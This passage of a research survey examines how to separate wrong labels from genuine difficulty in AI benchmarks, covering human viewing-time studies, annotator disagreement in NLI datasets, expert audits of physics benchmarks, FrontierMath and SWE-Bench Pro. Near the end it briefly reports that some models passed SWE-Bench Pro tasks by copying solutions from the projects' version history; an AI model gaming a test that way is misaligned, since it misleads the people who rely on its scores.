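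Researchers selected 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs that people took of objects in their homes. Models do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The researchers cropped each photograph around the object and showed it for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed immediately by a patterned image to interrupt further visual processing. The viewer then had unlimited time to choose one of 50 classes.

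Seven people saw each photograph at each of six durations, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. A photograph's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which most people chose the right class. Removing faulty photographs left 200,382 judgements on 4,771 photographs.

The two datasets were about equally hard for people, and both consisted mostly of easy photographs, so difficulty for people does not explain why models do worse on ObjectNet. The gap in model performance between the datasets was wider on photographs that people took longer to recognise. ObjectNet is significantly harder by measures of difficulty taken from models, such as how late in training a model learns an image. Unlike viewing time, these measures depend on what the model was trained on.

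Long viewing times also help check labels. If most people recognise an object after 10 seconds but not after 150 milliseconds, the photograph is hard and its label is probably right. If most still disagree with the label after 10 seconds, the label may be wrong or the object may be unrecognisable.

But the result depends on how carefully people work. When 12 people viewed 200 of the photographs in a laboratory, they scored nearly 100% at 10 seconds, about 10 points more than the online workers in the main experiment. Most of the online workers' errors at 10 seconds were therefore probably their own, and Mayo and colleagues suspect that the workers were distracted. With only the online scores, a reader might have concluded that up to a tenth of the labels were wrong.

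Cropping also removes background clutter, so the experiment measures only how hard an object is to recognise once someone has found it. *How hard can it be?* (2017) measured how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 uncropped photographs. Two datasets could be equally hard by one of these measures but differ on the other.

### When people disagree with each other

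People may disagree about an item even if it is neither hard nor mislabelled. If each annotator has a valid reason for their answer, the item is ambiguous, and researchers call the disagreement *human label variation*.

A few judgements per item are not enough to tell which items people really disagree on. For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new judgements on each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed with the label.

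In one item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the second sentence says she is listening to music. In another, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the second sentence says the person is falling to safety. For both items, three original annotators said the second sentence follows from the first, and two said it neither follows from nor contradicts the first. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neither" for the headphones item, but the group split 50 to 50 on the parachute item. The original headphones label looks like an error, and the parachute item looks ambiguous.

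Nie and colleagues summarise such votes by their *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose answer i. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.37 for the headphones and 1 for the parachute. Complete agreement gives 0.

Some dissenting votes are careless mistakes. To limit these, the researchers made workers pass a test, then mixed in items with a nearly unanimous answer and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. The remaining workers answered about 92% of these clear items correctly. Carelessness could therefore explain seven dissenting votes out of 100, but not fifty.

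The new majority label differed from the original on 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI items. These changes affect 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The 1.3-point difference is small compared with the 9.5-point gap between DIIN's scores on the two datasets, so this kind of label error probably explains little of the gap.

Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items where annotators agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. When annotators are evenly split, a few votes decide the majority label, and even an excellent solver can do little better than guess it. The drop in accuracy therefore does not mean that the contested items demand more skill.

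To estimate how well people could do, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 judgements on each of 200 items per dataset. On MultiNLI, the majority answer of this second group matched the original label only 66% of the time, about the same as the 67% for RoBERTa-Large on the full set of contested items. The second group scored 86% against the new majority labels and RoBERTa-Large scored 64%, a large gap that did not appear with the original labels.

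### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

A hundred votes show how divided people are, but not whether the minority has a good reason. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore had four annotators with training in computational linguistics label 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. The annotators could give an item more than one label.

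At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, which were anonymous and included their own, made sense for its label. A label counted as valid for an item if at least one person who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation, and as an error otherwise.

In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text doesn't settle this, because it gives no maximum. One answered yes and another no, but both later rejected their own explanations, so only the first two annotators' answer remained valid.

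By this rule, 129 (15%) of the 878 labels the annotators had proposed for the 500 items were errors, counting each label once per item. After the annotators had withdrawn these labels, the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. The 15% is the share of errors among the new annotators' proposed labels, not the share of wrong labels in MultiNLI.

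The researchers then tested how well other methods find these errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Basis of the ranking | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15% |
| Training records, as in dataset cartography | 24% |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers | 35% |
| First-round votes of the four annotators | 42% |
| GPT-4's judgements of the explanations | 46% |
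| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 47% |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that a few trained annotators can find errors better than a large crowd. But the comparison favours the four annotators. If three of them chose a label, all three must reject their own explanations before it counts as an error, so this definition makes labels with more of their votes less likely to be errors. The rankings based on explanations also used information that the crowd's votes and the training records lacked.

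The definition also depends on how willing people are to admit a mistake. In the preprint item, two annotators accepted the explanation for "no" that its own author rejected. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates the sources of variation. In its simplest form, annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t is

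Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ represents the item's true label, βⱼ its difficulty, ρᵢ the annotator's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ passing influences such as fatigue. An extended version lets annotators differ in what they believe the right label is.

When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only cases where annotators rejected their own explanations, the rates hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied greatly between annotators (1.19). An annotator one standard deviation above the average had more than three times the average odds of rejecting their own explanation.

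They conclude that most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than random mistakes. But four annotators are too few to estimate these differences precisely, and a different four could have produced a different error rate on the same items. Two annotators may also agree consistently because they share a bad habit, which would look the same in the data as a shared valid interpretation.

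### Why disagreement cannot stand in for difficulty

Collecting many human judgements is expensive, so researchers sometimes use models' uncertainty to estimate where people would disagree, or human disagreement to estimate what models will find hard. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, tested both substitutions with 29 models on the SNLI and MultiNLI parts of ChaosNLI and on DynaSent, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

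They compared the entropy of the human votes with two kinds of model measure. The first ignores the label, such as how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The second uses the label, such as the average probability that models give it during training, known as "confidence" in dataset cartography. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the items in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The first number in each cell is for 24 small BERT models, and the second is for five larger models of about a billion parameters.

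| Dataset | Human disagreement and model uncertainty | Human disagreement and low confidence in training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.37 |
| MultiNLI | −0.01 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| DynaSent | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.19 |

Most of the correlations are positive but weak, and they vary with the dataset and the models. The ChaosNLI figures may understate the relationship, because the dataset includes only items on which the original annotators disagreed. DynaSent has no such restriction, but its five judgements per item give only a rough measure of disagreement.

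The measures taken from models also conflict with each other. Models tend to be confident on items that nearly all of them get right and on items that nearly all of them get wrong, and less confident in between, so plotting uncertainty against failure gives an upside-down U. If models are confident on many items in dataset Y, those items may be easy, or the models may all be choosing an answer other than the label.

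Models are somewhat more likely to fail items that people disagree about. When an SNLI item that most of the small models failed is paired with one that most of them solved, the failed item had more human disagreement in 72% of pairs. If disagreement and failure were unrelated, this would be 50%. On MultiNLI the figure was 58%. Mickus and colleagues also found a few items on which people largely agreed but most models failed. These are good candidates for items that are hard for models, since a label with such broad support is unlikely to be wrong.

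Training models to predict the full distribution of human votes, rather than only the majority label, improved some of the correlations on DynaSent, but they remained low. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) trained a model to predict individual annotators' answers on three subjective datasets, and found that its confidence was lower for answers that departed from the majority. This is compatible with the low correlations on DynaSent, because a model can recognise unusual answers without predicting well how many people will give them.

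A model's low confidence while training on dataset Y therefore does not show that people disagree more about Y's items, nor does high human disagreement show that Y's correctly labelled items are harder for models. To explain a score gap, training confidence, human disagreement and the difficulty of correctly labelled items have to be measured separately.

### Where human comparisons fail

Equal human scores on two datasets are evidence about label quality only when people do much better than chance. Suppose non-experts guess every answer in two datasets of graduate-level physics questions with four options each. They match right and wrong labels equally often, so h and r are both 25%, and they score about 25% on both datasets even if a fifth of the labels in one are wrong.

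Partial expertise can also mislead when one dataset has more of the items people find hard. When Shankar and colleagues left out the dog breeds, their five participants' scores rose by an average of nearly 2 points on both datasets. If dataset Y had many more dogs than dataset X, people would do worse on Y even if every label were right. Reporting scores separately for each kind of item, as Shankar and colleagues recommend for dogs, other animals and objects, makes this effect easier to spot.

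Fatigue can also create a gap. The median person took 36 hours to label the 2,000 photographs. If everyone had finished ImageNet before starting ImageNetV2, their ImageNetV2 scores could have fallen from tiredness or risen from practice. Mixing the datasets in random order spreads these effects evenly between them, but long sessions can still lower people's scores on both.

Only a handful of people in the world may be able to answer the hardest questions without help. If each answered a few items, their scores would be too imprecise to compare two datasets, and some of them may have written the questions. They can contribute more by working slowly through the disputed items, with references, to check whether each recorded answer is right.

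## Expert audits of benchmark questions and answers

In an *expert audit*, specialists read each question with its recorded answer and a model's attempt. They attribute each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the item. They attribute a failure to the item if the recorded answer is wrong or the question is not well posed.

One question in PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds. It gives no distance, speed or timing data. The labeled answer is 33 nanoseconds, and the model GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information given does not determine the answer. The results table counts this reply as an ordinary failure, but anyone who knows some physics can see that the question is at fault.

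### Six physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an audit by faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale University. They wanted to know why models scored so low on physics benchmarks when physicists who used the models found them very capable.

The audit covered six benchmarks in two groups. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw mainly on existing exercises and examinations, so models may have seen some of the questions in training. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt covers research-level problems from most areas of physics.

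For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one per question in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The reviewers saw all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, and the 56 of 70 questions in CritPt for which a specialist could be found.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty item | Grader error | Model error |
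|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 failures | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 56 failures | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, the reviewers blamed the grader or the item for 148 of 152 failures. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where a program compares formulas by fixed rules. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model's answer, P/(3√6), equals the label, (√6/18)P, but the program gave it no credit. UGPhysics had few grader errors, probably because a language model also checks the answers there.

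Most of the failures on HLE-Physics came from faulty items. One question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The label is −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The question's author derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct answer is 2 − √2, which the model gave.

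When an item was faulty, the reviewers recorded the fault as the cause of the failure, even if the model's answer was also bad. They therefore counted the failures that are not evidence against the model, and this count is higher than the number of failures in which the model's answer was correct.

### Where the extra points came from

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from the four benchmarks on which they had reviewed only failures. They then retested the models, using a language model to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the label. HLE-Physics kept 116 of its 202 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score on it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

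Removing questions that a model fails raises its score mechanically. If the audit removes a share f of the questions and the model had earned nothing on them, its score goes from A to

A′ = A/(1 − f),

without a single better answer. This is also the most that removal can achieve, since any marks that the model had earned on the removed questions would be lost. The table compares this limit with GPT-5.6-Sol's actual scores.

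| Benchmark | Questions kept | Original score | Highest score from removal alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions could add at most 5 points, so better grading must account for nearly all of the rise. The original PHYBench score is also unusually strict because Ansari and colleagues counted only answers with full marks, although the benchmark has a partial-credit score.

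On HLE-Physics, removing questions could by itself explain the entire rise in score. GPT-5.6-Sol earned the equivalent of 95.5 correct answers on the original 202 questions and 91.2 on the 116 that remained. The reliability of the higher score therefore depends on how well the reviewers judged the 86 removed questions to be faulty.

The reviewers needed a different method for CritPt because its official answers are private. They solved the questions themselves and used their own answers as the key. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 questions. On the 56 reviewed questions, with the wording unchanged, the model scored 82.6% against the reviewers' key. It scored 87.5% after the reviewers repaired 19 questions and excluded two.

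The choice of questions explains little of the first jump. Even if the model had failed all 14 unreviewed questions in the original evaluation, its score on the other 56 would have been only about 40%. At least 42 points must therefore come from differences between the two evaluations, which Ansari and colleagues also consider the main cause. These differences include the answer key, the grader, and possibly the tools the model was given. Without the official answers, nobody outside the benchmark's team can tell how many of the 42 points come from wrong labels and how many from correct answers that the official grader rejected.

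Repairing the questions added only about 5 points, although 21 of the 56 were faulty. One faulty question asks for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins but doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The model must often have guessed correctly what the reviewers meant, because to score 82.6% it would have needed to match their answers on 54% of the faulty questions even if it had solved all 35 sound ones every time.

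The corrected scores help explain the gap between CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, which experts wrote in much the same way.

| Model | CMT-Benchmark, original | CritPt, original | CMT-Benchmark, corrected | CritPt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.0% | 32.3% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 28.6% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 17.7% | 78.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.5% | 5.4% | 54.6% | 28.2% |

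The 29-point gap disappears for GPT-5.6-Sol, but a gap of 23 to 26 points remains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. With about 50 questions in each set, the standard error of these gaps is roughly 9 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. CritPt therefore seems to be harder than CMT-Benchmark for weaker models. It may also be harder for the strongest models, since GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 ran at a higher reasoning setting on CritPt.

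### What an audit of failures misses

Reviewers who check only the questions a model got wrong will miss every wrong label that the model's answer happened to match. For example, if four of ten questions have wrong labels and the model's answers match one of those labels, reviewing its failures can reveal at most the other three.

| Questions | Label | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Pass |
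| 6 | Right | Wrong | Fail |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Fail |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong, but different from the label | Fail |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | The same wrong answer as the label | Pass |

The model scores 7 out of 10. Reviewers who see only the three failures find two of the four wrong labels, on questions 7 and 8. Removing both questions raises the score to 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Reviewing all ten questions and removing the four mislabelled ones would give 5 out of 6, or 83%. Correcting the four labels instead would give 6 out of 10, or 60%, because the model answered only questions 1 to 5 and 7 correctly.

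Reviewing only the questions a model fails can miss many faulty ones. Reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found 30 faulty. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. A review of only the 14 it never solved would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions.

On HLE-Physics, nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed at least once in the audit run, so the count of 86 faulty questions is a minimum. The corrected score is probably affected less than this count. If 20 of the 104 had wrong labels that the model matched every time, removing them would lower its accuracy from the reported 79% to about 74% on the 96 questions left in the corrected set.

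Which failures the reviewers call faulty matters about as much. Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 failed questions on the four benchmarks and disagreed on 56. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the item or the grader, but for 13 HLE-Physics questions one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the model. If all 13 had stayed in the test and counted as failures, the corrected score could have been as low as 71%.

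These reviewers, all doctoral students in physics, also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them more likely to doubt the label. Reviewers for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt worked more independently, because they were asked to outline their own approach before reading any official solution. But only one person reviewed each of those questions.

### Questions that the model still missed

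After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Ansari and colleagues examined those 45 questions and found several recurring mistakes.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a different question. In one problem about particle physics diagrams, it found the three required factors (48, 16 and 128) on every attempt. The question asks for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals. In a problem about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question explicitly excludes.

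In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allows. For example, it answered yes on all four attempts when asked whether a material must be a superconductor. But the question allows for electrons that cannot move between sites, and such a material cannot superconduct.

The model also applied correct results where they do not hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they land. That rule describes the fragments at a single moment, but they may land at different times.

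Nineteen of the 45 questions are from HLE-Physics. Reviewers had examined only 12 of the questions that stayed in that benchmark, so at least seven of the 19 were not covered by the original audit. Some of these could still have wrong labels, although the mistakes described above look like genuine failures.

Humanity's Last Exam as a whole still leaves room for improvement. Its makers have released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

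### Platinum benchmarks

Leading models scored around 95% on GSM8K, and many researchers attributed the remaining errors to bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned GSM8K and other older, easier datasets so that a score of 100% would be attainable and any remaining error would be the model's. They called the cleaned datasets *platinum benchmarks*.

They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This catches more faults than reviewing only the questions that a single model always fails, because a faulty question is missed only if every model's answer matches its label. Some are still missed, for example when all the models answer an ambiguous question as its author intended. The table shows the results for some of the samples.

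| Dataset | Questions sampled | Removed as badly written | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| TabFact, claims about tables | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, reading tests | 750 | 193 | 16 |

Across the fourteen datasets without images, the auditors removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to 26. Bad questions were about twelve times as common as wrong answers to good ones. The reading tests had the most problems, often because a question had more acceptable answers than anyone could list. Some questions made no sense. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, and one crowd worker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't".

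In GSM8K, SVAMP and TabFact, the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models, so the models must have matched the labels on many faulty questions. If 9% of GSM8K is faulty, as in the sample, a model that scores 95% has matched the labels on at least four-ninths of the faulty questions.

Even so, the models also made real mistakes. On most of the cleaned datasets, none of the models from early 2025 scored 100%. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. The only sensible answer is the coffee, but most of the models got this wrong. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Dismissing the last 5% of errors as bad labels would have hidden these weaknesses.

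### Changing the labels and keeping the answers

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* scores the same answers to the same items against successive versions of the labels, so only the corrections change the score. Testing a model again after an audit would add ordinary variation between runs, and removing questions would change the test.

The word-sense dataset has 4,917 items, and Maru and colleagues had already corrected its labels in 2022. The check for remaining errors used eight versions of GPT-5.5, which each answered every item. The 363 items where at least six answers differed from the label went to human review.

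Three professional lexicographers then chose the best sense for each item, without seeing each other's choices or knowing which sense was the current label. If at least two agreed, their choice became the label. If at least two could not answer, or all three chose different senses, the item was removed. They changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. For example, in one sentence talks have gone on "for the past week". The old label defined "week" as a period of seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of any period of seven days.

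The table gives the accuracy of four systems on the 4,861 items that remained. ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained for the task on labelled examples.

| System | Original labels | Labels corrected in 2022 | Labels corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

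SANDWiCH ranked first under the original labels. Under the latest labels, it scores about 10 points below the language models, although no system's answers changed. Wrong labels had hidden most of the difference between SANDWiCH and the language models.

Using models to choose items for review favours the models, since a label could change only if GPT-5.5 disagreed with it. The lexicographers also saw highlights on the senses that earlier annotators and automatic systems had considered plausible, which may have influenced their decisions. But Claude Fable 5, which was released after the selection was complete, still gained 3.3 points from the latest corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Similarities between the models could explain part of that gain.

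Scoring old answers against new labels also tests whether a model has memorised the published labels. A model that has memorised them will repeat the old mistakes and lose marks when the labels are corrected. Because GPT-5.5's answers were used to select the items, models from families outside the panel are a better check. The leading ones gained between 65 and 76 points on the 211 corrected items. A model can gain 65 points only if it matched the old labels on fewer than 18% of those items, so these models had not memorised most of the wrong labels. SANDWiCH lost marks after both corrections, perhaps because it had learned the earlier annotators' habits from its training examples.

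The corrected dataset includes a unique, improbable string of text to help detect memorisation in future. A model that reproduces the string has probably trained on the data.

Many of the remaining errors involve distinctions that people also find hard to make. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the items they reviewed (chance-corrected agreement was 0.54). When the researchers merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 98.7%.

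### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. It has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. Most of the problems are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then had people check the problems thoroughly.

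The final count was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. FrontierMath answers are often large whole numbers, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by luck. A perfect solver that matched none of the wrong answers would have scored about 58% on the old version.

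Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Removing problems explains little of the rise, because 338 of the 350 remain. By the formula above, removing the other 12 could raise a score of 50% to at most 52%. When the new version was released, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The old version also shows a score gap that label errors do not explain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, so Tier 4 was, if anything, slightly less faulty. The gap is more likely due to Tier 4's harder problems. Repeated connection errors caused a small part of it by making three of the 48 private Tier 4 problems count as wrong.

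Epoch AI had already fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and regrading the stored answers gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other had an error in the problem statement. Epoch AI ran the corrected problem again on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it, which suggests the problem was hard even without the error.

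Since the June revision, scores on Tier 4 have almost reached the maximum. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. As with ImageNet-A, such a high score is good evidence that the labels are right. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Epoch AI now has an initiative to audit benchmarks.

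### SWE-Bench Pro and tests as labels

In programming datasets such as SWE-Bench Pro, the hidden tests are both the label and the grader. They are bad labels if they reject code that meets the task description or accept code that doesn't.

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July it also audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

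1. AI agents inspected each task's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. After several such passes, a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
2. Five experienced software engineers judged each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original solution before seeing the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

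OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The faults fall into four main groups, which affect scores in different ways.

| Fault | Effect | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | Working solutions fail over details that the description never specifies | Grader error |
| Description is incomplete | Solutions fail because they lack a feature that nobody could infer | Ambiguous item |
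| Tests check too little | Incomplete solutions pass | Grader error that raises scores |
| Description is misleading | Solutions that follow it fail | Contradictory item |

Many of these faults arise because SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Programmers on such projects often settle the details in long discussions. They also write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution to the same problem.

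This audit was more likely than the physics audit to find faults that raise scores. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. But nobody reports a human check of the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. Reviewing a random sample of all tasks would help estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed.

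The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The tasks stayed the same, so faults in them cannot explain the rise, but those faults make the 80.3% hard to interpret. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound and 249 are broken. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it passes every sound one, it must also pass at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little are the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model must pass at least about 36 tasks with other main faults, such as a requirement missing from the description.

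A model that passes a task with a missing requirement may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark and calls for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

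## Dividing a score gap between difficulty and label error

To explain a score gap between two benchmarks, reviewers have to audit both in the same way, because stricter reviewers find more errors in any dataset. The following procedure estimates how much of one model's score gap remains on correctly labelled items.

1. Check that the gap is larger than chance would produce.
2. Grade both datasets with the same program and settings.
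3. Draw random items from each dataset, including items that the model passed.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and hide where each item came from.
5. Have reviewers answer each item before they see its label or any model's answer.
6. Plant some known errors to measure how many the reviewers miss.
7. Rescore the model on the items whose labels the reviewers have verified.

### Ruling out chance and grading

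Datasets X and Y contain different items, so luck in the choice of items affects each score separately. If the two scores have standard errors SE_X and SE_Y, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_X² + SE_Y²).

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's, which may have had easier questions. When two models take the same exam, researchers can compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty. They can't do that with one model's scores on two datasets. Questions that share a passage also need an adjustment, because a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this adjustment.

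Running the model again helps only a little. Let B be the variance of the success rate between items, W the average variance between runs on the same item, R the number of runs and N the number of items. The variance of the score is then

(B + W/R)/N,

so more runs shrink only the second term. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all 495 results as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems.

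Retraining a model can change its score much more than rerunning it. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), scores from three runs of one finished model had a standard deviation of less than half a point on every task measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with different seeds and found that scores varied by roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Researchers should therefore measure the gap on several trained copies if their claim is about a training recipe rather than one finished model. For one finished model, the 15-point gap between X and Y is far too large to be due to chance if each dataset has 1,000 items.

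A difference in grading could explain the score gap. In a test with open-ended questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule that checks for containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. At those rates, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score about 47% under exact matching and 68% under the looser rule.

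Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem in their corrected physics scores by grading all six benchmarks with the same procedure. The prompt and any AI judge should also be the same for both datasets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variation caused by prompts and judges doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. Even a shared grader may fail more often on one dataset, for example if the answers in Y are formulas and those in X are whole numbers, so people should check a sample of its decisions on both.

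### Auditing without knowing the answer

The sample has to include items that the model passed, because reviewers who see only failures will miss the wrong labels that the model matched. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) drew two separate samples from each of three new benchmarks, one at random and one from problems that at least one of two strong models had failed. In the machine-learning benchmark, the recorded answer was wrong for 3 of 100 random problems and 1 of 15 failed ones. Only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's error rate. Expert reviewers solved every problem themselves, taking about 24 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need 320 hours to check 800 items.

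Reviewers may look harder for faults in Y if they know that models do badly on it, so they should see the two samples mixed. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), for example, two researchers judged 50 real and 50 synthetic cases of research plans with missing details, without knowing which were real. Mixing works only if nothing else reveals the source, so both datasets should appear in the same layout.

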